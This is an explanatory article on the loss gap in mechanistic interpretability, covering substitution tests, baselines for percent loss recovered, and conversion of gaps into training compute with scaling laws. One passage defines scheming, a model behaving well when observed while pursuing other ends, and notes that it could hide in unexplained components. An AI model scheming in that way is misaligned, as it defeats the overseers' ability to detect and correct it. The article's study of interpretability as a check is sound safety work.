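# How small the unexplained loss must be before interpretability can vouch for a language model

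## What the loss gap is

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers train these networks without designing their inner workings, and mostly cannot explain how a network makes a given prediction. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain this by breaking a network into parts and describing what each part does. Safety is one of their motives. In *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI hoped that the work would one day give "strong assurances" about how powerful models behave.

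The loss gap is the increase in a language model's text prediction error when researchers run an explanation in place of the part of the model it explains. They use this gap to measure how much of the model the explanation covers. An explanation can support a judgement that the model is safe only if it covers enough of the model.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) shows this difficulty in an experiment on GPT-4, a large model that OpenAI released in 2023. The experiment replaced the activations at one layer (the numbers that the layer passes on) with a reconstruction built from a dictionary of 16 million learned patterns. Compared with setting the activations to zero, the reconstruction preserved 98.2 percent of the model's predictive performance, but the remaining loss left GPT-4 predicting text only about as well as a model trained with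 a tenth of the computing power.

### Next-token loss

Next-token loss, which most papers call cross-entropy, measures how well a model predicts existing text. To calculate it, a researcher takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, then averages over all the tokens. The loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. A model that gave probability 1 to every correct token would have a loss of zero.

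Suppose a model is reading the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." After the first four words, it gives a probability of 0.5 to "is", then 0.8 to "Paris", then 0.25 to the full stop. The penalties are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39 nats, and their average, the loss over these three tokens, is 0.77. Replacing part of the model with an interpreted version then lowers the probability of "Paris" to 0.2 and leaves the other two unchanged. The penalty on "Paris" rises to 1.61 nats and the average rises to 1.23, so the loss gap is 0.46. The whole increase comes from "Paris", the only one of the three tokens that requires knowing a fact, but the average doesn't show this.

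The penalty on the full stop is different, because the writer could have carried on with a comma or an "and", and no reader could have known for certain which would come next. Text that records the tosses of a fair coin is a simpler example. The best possible predictor assigns 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to tails, and its average loss is 0.69 nats per toss however much data it is trained on. This is the irreducible loss. A predictor that always assigned 0.9 to heads would average 1.20 nats, and the extra 0.51 is its reducible loss.

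Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, used these two terms for the parts of the curve that a model's loss follows as the model grows: a constant that the loss approaches, and a remainder that keeps shrinking. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, write the split as an exact identity:

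next-token loss = H(next token given context) + average KL(true probabilities ‖ model's probabilities)

The entropy H depends only on the text. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only when the two are equal.

Nobody observes the irreducible loss of real text directly. As *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out, a model's loss on a single word does not reveal how much of it was unavoidable. Researchers instead train many models, fit a curve to their losses, and use the constant in the curve as the estimate. In 2020 Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful figure for language this way. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) fitted a constant of 1.69 nats per token, which "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu,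 Erdil and colleagues refitted the same formula to data read off one of that paper's charts and got 1.82. For web text from August 2026, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use a floor of 0.317 nats per byte, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. Since a token usually spans several bytes, this figure is not directly comparable with the earlier per-token figures.

Calculating the loss gap doesn't require an estimate of the irreducible loss. The original and altered networks run on the same text, so the irreducible part appears in both losses and cancels. It does matter for judging whether a gap is large. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a loss of 2.725 nats for Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, and a gap of 0.089 nats when a reconstruction replaces its activations, which is about 3 percent of the total loss. If the irreducible loss for this text were 1.8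 nats, the reducible loss would be about 0.9 nats, and the gap would be about a tenth of that. The 1.8 figure is only illustrative, because it comes from different text that was split into tokens differently.

### The substitution test

To measure the loss gap, a researcher chooses a component of the network, such as a single attention head (a unit that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones), a layer, or the activations passing between two layers. The researcher writes or trains an interpreted version of that component and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The network then runs on text held out from training, with the interpreted version's output replacing the component's own, so all later computations use the substitute. This modified network is called a replacement model. The loss gap is its next-token loss minus the original network's loss on the same text. *Expander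 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows this procedure for one layer and adds a run with the activations set to zero, as a baseline that counts as explaining nothing.

The substitute has to be tested inside the full network, because checking how closely it copies the component's output is not enough. Gao and colleagues explain that a reconstruction with some error left in it may have missed exactly the features that matter for behaviour. A less exact copy can also preserve the network's predictions better. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) kept only some of a layer's neurons and trained a linear correction on top. The result copied the layer's output much less exactly than a transcoder, a purpose-built substitute, but disturbed the network's predictions less, so part of what the transcoder reproduced made no difference to those predictions.

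Many papers report a KL divergence beside the loss gap or instead of it. This KL divergence compares the replacement model's probabilities with the original model's, while the loss gap compares each model's probabilities with the text. If the replacement does better than the original on some tokens and worse on others, the differences can cancel in the loss gap but not in the KL divergence.

### What researchers substitute

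The most demanding substitute is a rule that a person wrote. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, cites an image-recognition network in which researchers replaced a curve detector's parts with simple handmade ones. This has proved harder to do in language models. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, discusses replacing an "induction head" with a few lines of Python. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes whatever followed it. One participant guessed that the code would recover perhaps 10 to 20 percent of what the head contributes to the loss, measured against a head whose output is fixed at its average, and another thought this fitted earlier experiments. The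 estimate suggests that the head does a good deal besides strict induction.

Most recent work trains the substitute. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. In the version that Gao and colleagues use, an encoder scores every direction, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. A decoder then multiplies each remaining direction by its score and adds up the results. Training minimises the squared difference between this sum and the real activations. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, will stand for something a person can name, and many do. For example, one GPT-4 feature responds to phrases about flawed things, especially flawed people.

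A transcoder is similar in structure to an autoencoder, but it stands in for a step of the network's computation rather than re-expressing the network's state at one point. Each layer of a typical language model contains a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a block of neurons that processes each position in the text separately. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) defines a transcoder as a model that takes the MLP's input and approximates its output as a sparse sum of features.

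Parameter decomposition works on a model's weights, the numbers that are fixed once training ends. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits each weight matrix of a small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, into a sum of simple matrices, each the product of one column and one row. It also trains a second network to predict which of these pieces the model needs at each position in a text. Removing any combination of the other pieces should then leave the output unchanged. The final decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, with an average of 205 needed at each position.

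None of the trained substitutes puts a human explanation into the network. A sparse autoencoder can leave a small gap even if nobody understands half of its features, and OpenAI conceded that many of the GPT-4 features were still hard to interpret. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) also tested written descriptions of the features. A language model predicted how active each transcoder feature would be from its description, and these predictions replaced the true values in the network. With every feature simulated, the loss was about as bad as with the MLP's output set to zero, although calibrating the predictions better brought some improvement. So the gap that an autoencoder or transcoder leaves measures how much the dictionary misses, and misunderstanding the dictionary adds further loss.

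### One layer or the whole network

The GPT-4 result concerns a single layer, five sixths of the way through the network, with every other layer left as OpenAI had trained it. A small gap shows that the dictionary carries most of the information the later layers need from that layer. OpenAI acknowledged that the result does not explain how the earlier layers produced that information or what the later layers do with it.

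Replacing many layers at once is a harder test because each substitute receives input that earlier substitutes have distorted, and Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Tracing* that errors can compound from layer to layer. They replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to every later layer as well as their own, and left the attention heads in place. With their largest transcoder, the modified model agreed with the original on the most likely next token in half of the test prompts. They had picked prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence, so easy tokens did not inflate the score.

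To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. It adds back the transcoder's errors on that prompt at each point, so its output matches the original model's exactly. The gap is zero by construction. This isn't evidence that the explanation is complete, because the correction terms contain everything the features missed.

Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition has the widest coverage. It includes all 24 weight matrices in the attention and MLP layers and omits only those that convert tokens to vectors and back. For this same decomposition, the gap ranges from 0.01 to 0.31 nats depending on how strict the test is. The original model's loss was 2.71 nats, and the decomposed model's was 2.72 with every piece switched on. The loss rose to 2.84 when random amounts of the supposedly unneeded pieces were removed, and to 3.02 when only the pieces rated most clearly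 necessary were kept. The larger gaps are the relevant ones for claims that a few pieces account for each prediction, because with every piece switched on, the decomposed model is little more than the original written in another form.

### Why people wanted one number

Plausible explanations of neural networks are hard to check. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has often treated hypotheses as conclusions, and they list convincing interpretations that later proved false. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* discusses a neuron that seems to detect French text. Models contain several such neurons, and one participant in the discussion doubted that they all do the same thing. If they don't, much of a neuron's use to the model might lie in the difference between "this is French" and the neuron's actual value. A researcher who looks only at the passages where the neuron fires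 would miss this. Replacing the neuron with the rule "fire on French" and measuring the increase in loss would show how much the explanation leaves out.

The loss gap can be used to track research progress. For that purpose it only has to rank methods fairly, and nobody needs to know how small a gap would be good enough. Bushnaq and colleagues use it this way when they replace all four MLPs of their model and compare the rise in loss under parameter decomposition with the rise under transcoders that use a similar number of active parts. Parameter decomposition raised the loss less, but its clear advantage disappeared when they trained the methods on matching objectives, so even a ranking needs care.

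Vouching for a model requires a small loss gap. To vouch is to give evidence that a model lacks a dangerous property, such as a disposition to scheme, which means to behave well under observation while working towards other ends. Finding such a property is often easier, because a researcher who discovers the machinery of deception in one part of a network has learned something important even if the rest is unexplained. A researcher who explains most of the network and finds nothing has weaker evidence because, as one participant in the dialogue objected, the scheming could be in the components that nobody has explained.

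How much the gap matters therefore depends on what people want from interpretability, and some have changed their minds about that. Neel Nanda, who took part in the dialogue and runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had once hoped to reverse-engineer models fully. By July 2025, in an interview with Wiblin, Nanda saw the field as one useful tool among many. Interpretability can help find problems even when the gap is large, but it can't vouch for a model unless the gap is small. Even a small gap isn't enough. Bushnaq and colleagues call good reconstruction "necessary (though not sufficient)" for a decomposition to be faithful to the model's real mechanisms.

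## Percentage of loss recovered and the baseline behind it

Few people have a feeling for how bad a loss gap of 0.1 nats is. Many papers therefore convert the gap into a percentage, the loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (replacement model's loss − original model's loss) / (baseline's loss − original model's loss)

The fraction divides the loss gap by the rise in loss that the baseline causes. An explanation that does no better than the baseline scores 0 percent, and one that matches the original model scores 100 percent.

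Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats, its replacement model has a loss of 3, and setting the activations to zero raises the loss to 13. The replacement adds 1 nat and the zeroing baseline adds 11, so the explanation recovers 10 of the 11 nats, or about 91 percent of the loss. Real models give similar numbers. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) reports a loss of 1.97 nats for Pythia-2.8B, an openly available model, and 13.04 nats after zeroing its residual stream at layer 4. The residual stream is the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, so zeroing it cuts the later layers off from the text.

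The score changes when the baseline changes, even if the explanation stays the same. The table shows the score for the same 1-nat gap against five baselines, using illustrative losses.

| What counts as explaining nothing | Baseline's loss (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroed activations | 13 | 91% |
| Averaged activations | 9 | 86% |
| Token frequencies | 7.5 | 82% |
| Token pairs | 5.5 | 71% |
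| A smaller language model | 3.5 | 33% |

The usual alternative to replacing activations with zeros is to replace them with their mean over many texts. If the component is the residual stream, the later layers then receive the same numbers whatever the text is, so the predictions can't depend on the text. The best the model can do is roughly to give each token a probability equal to its share of the corpus, which is the token-frequency baseline. A token-pair baseline also uses the preceding token. Both baselines are easy to build. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) counts single tokens and adjacent pairs in the Pythia models' training text and converts the counts into probabilities. Both baselines also have the advantage of staying the same whichever component the researcher replaces.

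When the baseline is a smaller language model, the score depends heavily on which model the researcher picks. If the smaller model had a loss of 2.8 nats instead of 3.5, the explanation in the example would score minus 25 percent, because the smaller model would predict text better than the replacement model does.

Some scores with similar names use no baseline. The blog post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) divides the gap by the original model's loss, which would give 50 percent for the example. It warns that this is not the usual measure.

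### Why zeroed activations flatter an explanation

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (July 2026), for example, still uses zeroing. The objection is that zeroing can make a network perform worse than one that has learned nothing.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured a normal loss of 2.54 nats for Gemma-7B, an open model from Google. Zeroing the residual stream at each of four layers in turn raised the loss to 16.2, 30.4, 19.6 and 12.5 nats. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, and a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of 12.5 nats. Zeroing at the last of the four layers therefore gives the same loss as uniform guessing, and zeroing at the other three makes the model confidently wrong. At the layer where the loss reached 30.4 nats, an explanation that reduced Gemma to uniform guessing would still recover 64 percent of the loss.

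High scores are hard to compare for the same reason. The GPT-4 autoencoder recovered 98.2 percent of the loss, measured against a zeroing baseline. In Gemma-7B, the same percentage would leave a gap of 0.50 nats at the layer where zeroing does the most damage and 0.18 nats at the layer where it does the least.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues think averaged activations are easier to justify as a baseline than zeros. When almost none of an autoencoder's features are active, its score falls towards zero against averages, as it should for a dictionary that contributes nothing, but stays positive against zeros. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses averages, on the grounds that zeros can disrupt the way many models encode token positions and can push later layers into states unlike anything in training. The damage then looks larger than the missing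 information alone would make it.

Some constants do less damage than the average when they replace a component's output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, searched for the constant that does the least, to minimize the damage that comes from feeding the network misleading input. They tested GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model, on sentences that it has to complete with the right person's name. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1 percent as much damage as zeroing and 33 percent as much as averaging. An explanation of such a component that scores 95 percent against zeros would score about 55 percent against the best constant. The task is narrow, and the ratio may well differ on ordinary text.

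The percentage depends as much on which component is replaced as on what replaces it in the baseline. At layer 13 of Gemma-7B, zeroing the residual stream adds 27.8 nats to the loss, but zeroing the MLP's output adds only 0.045 and zeroing the attention output 0.014, because the rest of the stream is left intact. An explanation that adds 0.02 nats would therefore score 99.9 percent if it replaced the residual stream, 56 percent if it replaced the MLP's output and minus 43 percent if it replaced the attention output. For this reason, Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that the plain gap in nats may be more informative than the percentage when researchers compare different parts of a model.

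Their own results include scores above 100 percent. At layer 27 of Gemma-7B, some autoencoders for the attention output lowered the model's loss. The team traced this to a mismatch between their text and Gemma's training text. Even replacing the activations at that point with their average improved the predictions.

### Ranking methods and judging them

In April 2024, the same team announced an earlier version of the paper, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, on the AI Alignment Forum. The paper introduced a type of autoencoder that decides separately which features are active and how strong they are, and compared it with ordinary autoencoders using loss recovered against zeros. In the comments, Leo Gao, the lead author of the GPT-4 experiment, asked why zeroing was the relevant baseline. Gao had found that zeroing destroys the loss completely, and guessed that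 GPT-2 would probably recover 90 percent of GPT-4's loss on this measure, despite having a tiny fraction of GPT-4's capabilities.

Plausible numbers reproduce Gao's guess. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) measured a loss of 3.05 nats for GPT-2 Small on web text. If GPT-4's loss on the same text were 2 nats, and zeroing its activations raised that to 13, GPT-2 Small would recover 90 percent of the loss.

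Two of the paper's authors replied, and neither defended zeroing as a good baseline. Neel Nanda preferred averages but thought the choice made no difference to a paper that only compared one kind of autoencoder with another. Arthur Conmy explained that the team had kept zeros mostly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work. Zeros are also a little easier to explain, since using an average means choosing which texts to average over. The revised paper reports the underlying losses so readers can rescale the scores.

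The revision also explains why a new baseline changes the scores but not the ranking of the methods. For a given model, component and test text, the original loss and the baseline's loss are both constants, so the score is a linear function of the gap. This is a sound defence of the paper's comparison, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to vouch for a model, because they must decide whether 98 percent is enough, and the answer depends on the baseline. Gao suggested converting the gap into training compute instead, and Nanda and Conmy both saw some use in that, although they expected it to be difficult or expensive.

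### The difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4

A more demanding baseline may not fix the problem. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant argued that GPT-2 Small's loss is most of the way to GPT-4's even when the baseline is averaged activations. An explanation could then score well while covering nothing that makes GPT-4 more capable than GPT-2 Small. Another participant proposed measuring what percentage of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 an explanation accounts for. The reply was that this only rescales the percentage measured against a token-frequency baseline.

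The reply is correct, and a line of algebra shows it. The gap is the same in both scores, so only the denominators differ:

unexplained share, GPT-2 baseline = unexplained share, frequency baseline × (frequency loss − GPT-4's loss) / (GPT-2's loss − GPT-4's loss)

With illustrative losses of 7.5 nats for token frequencies, 3 for GPT-2 and 2 for GPT-4, changing the baseline from token frequencies to GPT-2 multiplies the unexplained percentage by 5.5. An explanation that recovers 98 percent against token frequencies recovers 89 percent against GPT-2, because the unexplained 2 percent becomes 11 percent. A score of 90 percent becomes 45 percent, and 80 percent becomes minus 10 percent. The new scores follow from the old ones and the three losses, so they add no information about the explanation.

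The new scale's zero point is easier to interpret, because a score of zero means that the replacement model predicts text as well as GPT-2. But a score of 89 percent doesn't mean that the explanation covers 89 percent of what GPT-4 does better than GPT-2. Because the gap is an average, the missing 11 percent could fall on easy tokens that both models predict well, or entirely on the tokens where GPT-4 is ahead. One participant in the dialogue conceded that an explanation with a mediocre score might contain much that is specific to GPT-4, but added that you can't tell from the score whether it does.

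### The copy-suppression head

A single component should be easier to explain than a whole model. McDougall and colleagues studied one attention head in GPT-2 Small and described its main role across ordinary web text, which they call copy suppression. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared, the head attends to the earlier appearance and lowers that token's score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict a second "love". The head attends to the first "love" and lowers the score for repeating it, which leaves more probability for "war".

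To measure how much of the head's behavior this description covers, the researchers replaced everything else the head does with averages. At each position, the reduced head could draw only on the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly as the next token. From each of these, it could pass on only a reduction in that same token's score. The researchers measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original ones, using the head's average output as the baseline. The reduced head preserved 76.9 percent of the head's effect.

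The same reduced head recovers 82 percent when scored by the net change in loss, but 45 percent when scored by the absolute change in loss on each token. The full head makes predictions worse on almost as many tokens as it improves, so much of its effect cancels out in the net figure.

As a control, the team applied the same restrictions to the other heads in the last three layers. None scored as high as 76.9 percent, which supports their account of this head. But many kept more than half of their effect, so a score of 50 percent is weak evidence that a head suppresses copies.

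The rule limits which tokens the reduced head may draw on, but the original network still determines how much attention each of those tokens gets. In a stricter test, the researchers computed the attention from the explanation itself, using only the part of the model's state that points towards the predicted token. The score fell to 25 percent, even though they left the head's output alone. They raised it to 61 percent by extending the rule to related forms, such as plurals and capitalised words, and by fitting two numbers for every token in the vocabulary. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Nanda, who co-wrote the paper, put the score for a more specific explanation at 30 to 40 percent, and another participant objected that this explanation was incomplete.

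McDougall and colleagues looked at the 57 cases out of 6,000 in which the improved version of the strict test did worst. In 39 of them the head was attending mostly to a capitalised word, and they concluded that their rule was probably missing instances of copy suppression. The low scores therefore don't show that the head has another, hidden job. But even for this head, whose purpose people can state in a sentence, the share of behaviour they can account for ranges from a quarter to four fifths, depending on the test.

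### Closing the gap without explaining anything

GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the step to 61 percent required fitting about 100,000 numbers. These numbers improved the score, but a person can't read them as an account of what the head does. A researcher who is free to add unexplained material can recover all of the loss.

The easiest way to eliminate the gap between a replacement model and the original is to use the network's own neurons as the explanation. The two models are then identical, but we learn nothing from the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues turned this into a useful baseline by setting neurons with activations below a threshold to zero and varying the threshold. A low threshold keeps nearly all the neurons and copies the original closely, while a high one keeps only the strongest activations, which are easier to interpret. A trained dictionary is worth having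 only if it beats this baseline. Theirs did so by a wide margin on reconstruction error, sparsity and automated ratings of feature interpretability.

The same team's local replacement model also closes the gap, by adding corrections called error terms. To measure the features' contribution, the team traces influence through a graph whose nodes include both features and error terms. On one representative prompt, features supplied 80 percent of the input to the nodes, weighted by each node's importance. But the researchers could trace only 61 percent of the influence on the output back to the words of the prompt, and the rest started from error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the figures were 78 and 37 percent, though the error terms would bring the loss gap to zero in both cases.

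Error terms sometimes hide what a safety researcher would want to see. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, for password-stealing software, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't tell what had triggered the refusal. They suspect the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text.

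An exact match in output doesn't guarantee a match in mechanism either. When the team disturbed the local replacement model and the original in the same way, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences grew considerably in later layers.

Other researchers build the unexplained part into the model from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs trained to pass its predictions through a layer of concepts. Just before the output, the model's state is a sum of three parts:

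state = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The known concepts are 33,732 labelled concepts that the developers chose in advance. The unknown concepts are about 101,000 more that the model learns without labels. The residual is whatever the known and unknown concepts don't reproduce, so the three always sum to the full state.

To find out what the residual contributes, the team trained a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, with and without it. Without the residual, the loss was higher throughout training. (Steerling fills in masked tokens, so this is not next-token loss.) Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage, levelled off at about 0.31 without the residual, compared with 0.36 with it. Guessing among HellaSwag's four options would score 0.25, so removing the residual eliminated almost half of the model's margin over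 chance. The team's measure of how much of the prediction passes through concepts rose to 1.0, but the team points out that this was true by construction, because the prediction had nothing else to pass through. They kept the residual in the final design.

Even a perfect score would not have meant a fully readable model, because the measure also counts the unlabelled concepts. The loss can also be a poor guide to how much of the prediction an explanation covers. In another experiment, Madsen and colleagues compressed the table that stores the unknown concepts, and the share of the prediction passing through concepts fell from about 0.90 to 0.80. The loss and the benchmark scores did not change, because the residual carried more of the prediction.

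### Size and readability

A loss gap is informative only if we also know how large the explanation is and how much of it people can understand. Autoencoder papers usually account for size by plotting loss recovered against the average number of active features per token. Any autoencoder approaches 100 percent loss recovered if enough features are active, so the number it needs is the useful comparison. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the gated autoencoder typically needed half as many active features as an ordinary one for a comparable reconstruction.

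The number of active features is only part of an explanation's size. A dictionary with one entry for every passage in the test set would need only one active feature at a time and leave no gap in loss, but it would be a lookup table. Real dictionaries are far from that extreme, but they are still large. The biggest one that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. A person can read the features behind one prediction, but would have to account for all 10 million to rule out a dangerous mechanism anywhere in the model.

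Even for one prediction, people usually have to cut the explanation down before they can follow it, so the version they read is less complete than the one that produced the headline score. On a prompt that asks for an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, meaning that features still in the graph supplied 87 percent of the important inputs. Cutting the graph to 55 nodes, the team's default, lowered the score to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 lowered it to 0.58.

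Readability is harder to measure than size. Rajamanoharan et al. had team members and colleagues rate 342 features without knowing which type of autoencoder each came from. The raters looked for an explanation that fitted each feature's behaviour, especially on the examples where it was most active, and found the two types about equally interpretable. This test is lenient because a label can fit the strongest examples and fail on weaker ones. Ameisen et al. acknowledge that their own labels are typically much too coarse to account for exactly when and how strongly a feature is active. That fits the earlier finding that replacing feature values with predictions from written descriptions did about as much damage as removing the MLP's output.

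Readable features may also not be the ones the network uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared autoencoders that had some parts frozen at random values with fully trained ones on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The fully trained ones reconstructed the activations better in all 30 comparisons. But their advantage was statistically significant in only 21 of 30 comparisons testing whether single features matched known concepts, and in 20 of 30 testing edits to the model's behaviour through its features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, cite this kind of result as a reason to distinguish evidence that a substitute works from evidence that it explains the network's computation, since the two support claims of different strength.

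## The gap converted into training compute

Developers can usually lower a model's loss by training it with more compute, and the relationship is regular enough that researchers can estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach a replacement model's loss. Dividing that estimate by the compute used to train the original model gives the compute recovered. A replacement model that recovers 30 percent predicts text about as well as an ordinary model trained with 30 percent of the original's compute. Researchers don't have to choose a baseline for what counts as explaining nothing, but they do need a reliable curve from compute to loss, which is harder to get.

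### From loss to compute

Researchers call such a curve a scaling law. Its simplest form is:

L(C) = E + kC^(−a)

Here L(C) is the loss of the best model that a compute budget C can train, E is the irreducible loss, and k and a are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. The term kC^(−a) is the reducible loss, and the exponent a determines how fast it shrinks as compute grows. If a is 0.154, ten times the compute leaves 70 percent of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute.

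The value of a comes from a more detailed law with two variables. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* fitted this formula to the final losses of more than 400 models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The N term is the loss added because the model is too small to match an ideal predictor, and the D term is the loss added because training stopped after a limited amount of text. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model is trained on less text.

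*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works out the best split. It writes D in terms of C and N, differentiates the loss with respect to N and sets the result to zero. The best N then grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)), and the best D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). Putting both back into the formula makes the two reducible terms fall at the same rate, which gives the exponent of the simpler law:

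a = αβ/(α + β)

The published exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, give 0.154. The unrounded ones, 0.3392 and 0.2849, give 0.155.

Now suppose the original model has a loss of L and the replacement model has a loss of L′. If an ordinary model could reach L′ with a fraction c of the original's compute, the scaling law requires that:

L′ − E = (L − E) × c^(−a)

Solving for c gives the compute recovered:

c = ((L − E)/(L′ − E))^(1/a)

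Solving for the loss gap instead gives the largest gap that a target value of c allows:

L′ − L = (L − E) × (c^(−a) − 1)

Because the exponent 1/a is about 6.5, even a small gap corresponds to a large reduction in effective training compute. A gap equal to 1 percent of the reducible loss corresponds to losing about 6 percent of the compute, and a gap equal to 10 percent corresponds to losing 46 percent. If the gap is as large as the reducible loss, only about 1 percent of the compute is left.

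### What 98.5 percent leaves out

Suppose a model has a loss of 1.893 nats. If the irreducible loss is 1.693 nats, the unrounded value from the original fit, then 0.2 nats of the model's loss is reducible. This would make it slightly better than Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that the same team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, whose reducible loss is about 0.23 nats by their formula. Suppose the baseline's loss is 5.6 nats above the model's, roughly where a token-frequency baseline would be. With a = 0.154, the allowed gaps are as follows.

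| Compute recovered | Allowed loss gap (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.085 | 98.5% |
| 50% | 0.023 | 99.6% |
| 90% | 0.0033 | 99.94% |
| 99% | 0.0003 | 99.994% |

Even when an explanation recovers 98.5 percent of the loss, the replacement model is only as good as a model trained with a tenth of the original model's compute, so the last 1.5 percent took the other nine tenths.

These figures depend on the fitted constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues found to be wrong. The original team had averaged the fitting error over data points instead of summing it, which made their optimiser stop too early, and one of the team's lead authors has confirmed this. The re-estimated constants are α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which raise a to 0.178. The irreducible loss also rises, to 1.817 nats.

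In the example, the larger exponent raises the allowable gap because loss now responds more strongly to compute, but the higher irreducible loss lowers it because only 0.076 of the model's 1.893 nats is still reducible. The next table shows the results of changing the exponent alone and then both constants.

| Compute recovered | Original constants | New exponent, reducible loss still 0.2 | New exponent and new irreducible loss |
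|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.085 nats (98.5%) | 0.101 nats (98.2%) | 0.039 nats (99.3%) |
| 50% | 0.023 nats (99.6%) | 0.026 nats (99.5%) | 0.010 nats (99.8%) |
| 90% | 0.0033 nats (99.94%) | 0.0038 nats (99.93%) | 0.0014 nats (99.97%) |

The share of compute recovered depends heavily on the irreducible loss and only slightly on the exponent. At a gap of 0.085 nats, it is 10 percent with the original constants and 1.5 percent with the new ones.

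The re-estimate deserves more weight because it fits the data better and implies a best ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio the original team used for Chinchilla. Their published constants imply about 70. But the re-estimated irreducible loss has a standard error of 0.03 nats, which is large compared with a reducible loss of 0.076. In the example, moving the irreducible loss by one standard error in either direction, with the exponent held fixed, changes a score of 10 percent to 18 percent or 3 percent.

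The two fits agree more closely on Chinchilla, which comes from the experiment they describe. The original constants predict a loss of 1.92 nats, of which 0.23 is reducible, and the new ones predict 1.97, of which 0.16 is reducible. A replacement that performed as well as a model trained with half of Chinchilla's compute would have a gap of 0.026 nats under the original fit and 0.021 under the new one. Much of the disagreement in the example arises because it subtracts a separately estimated irreducible loss from a given loss. For a trustworthy conversion, researchers should therefore measure the replacement's loss on the same kind of text, with the same tokenization, used for the models behind the curve.

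A fit to another corpus supports this. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) used results from C4, a collection of web pages, and forced α and β to be equal. Its constants give a = 0.176, almost the same as the re-estimate, and an irreducible loss of 1.87 nats. Exponents seem to carry over between corpora fairly well, but irreducible losses should differ because some text is more predictable than other text.

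### Better models allow smaller gaps

The allowed gap is proportional to the original model's reducible loss, so it shrinks as models improve. With a = 0.154, a replacement model that keeps half the original's training compute can have a gap of at most 0.023 nats if the reducible loss is 0.2, 0.011 if it is 0.1, and 0.006 if it is 0.05. If the baseline's loss is 5.6 nats above the original's, these gaps correspond to recovering 99.6, 99.8 and 99.9 percent of the loss. Each tenfold increase in the original's training compute cuts the allowed gap by about 30 percent.

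A method that leaves the same gap in every model therefore preserves a smaller share of the training compute in stronger models. A gap of 0.023 nats leaves half the compute at a reducible loss of 0.2, about a quarter at 0.1 and about 9 percent at 0.05. The share falls because the last few hundredths of a nat take far more training to gain in a strong model than in a weak one.

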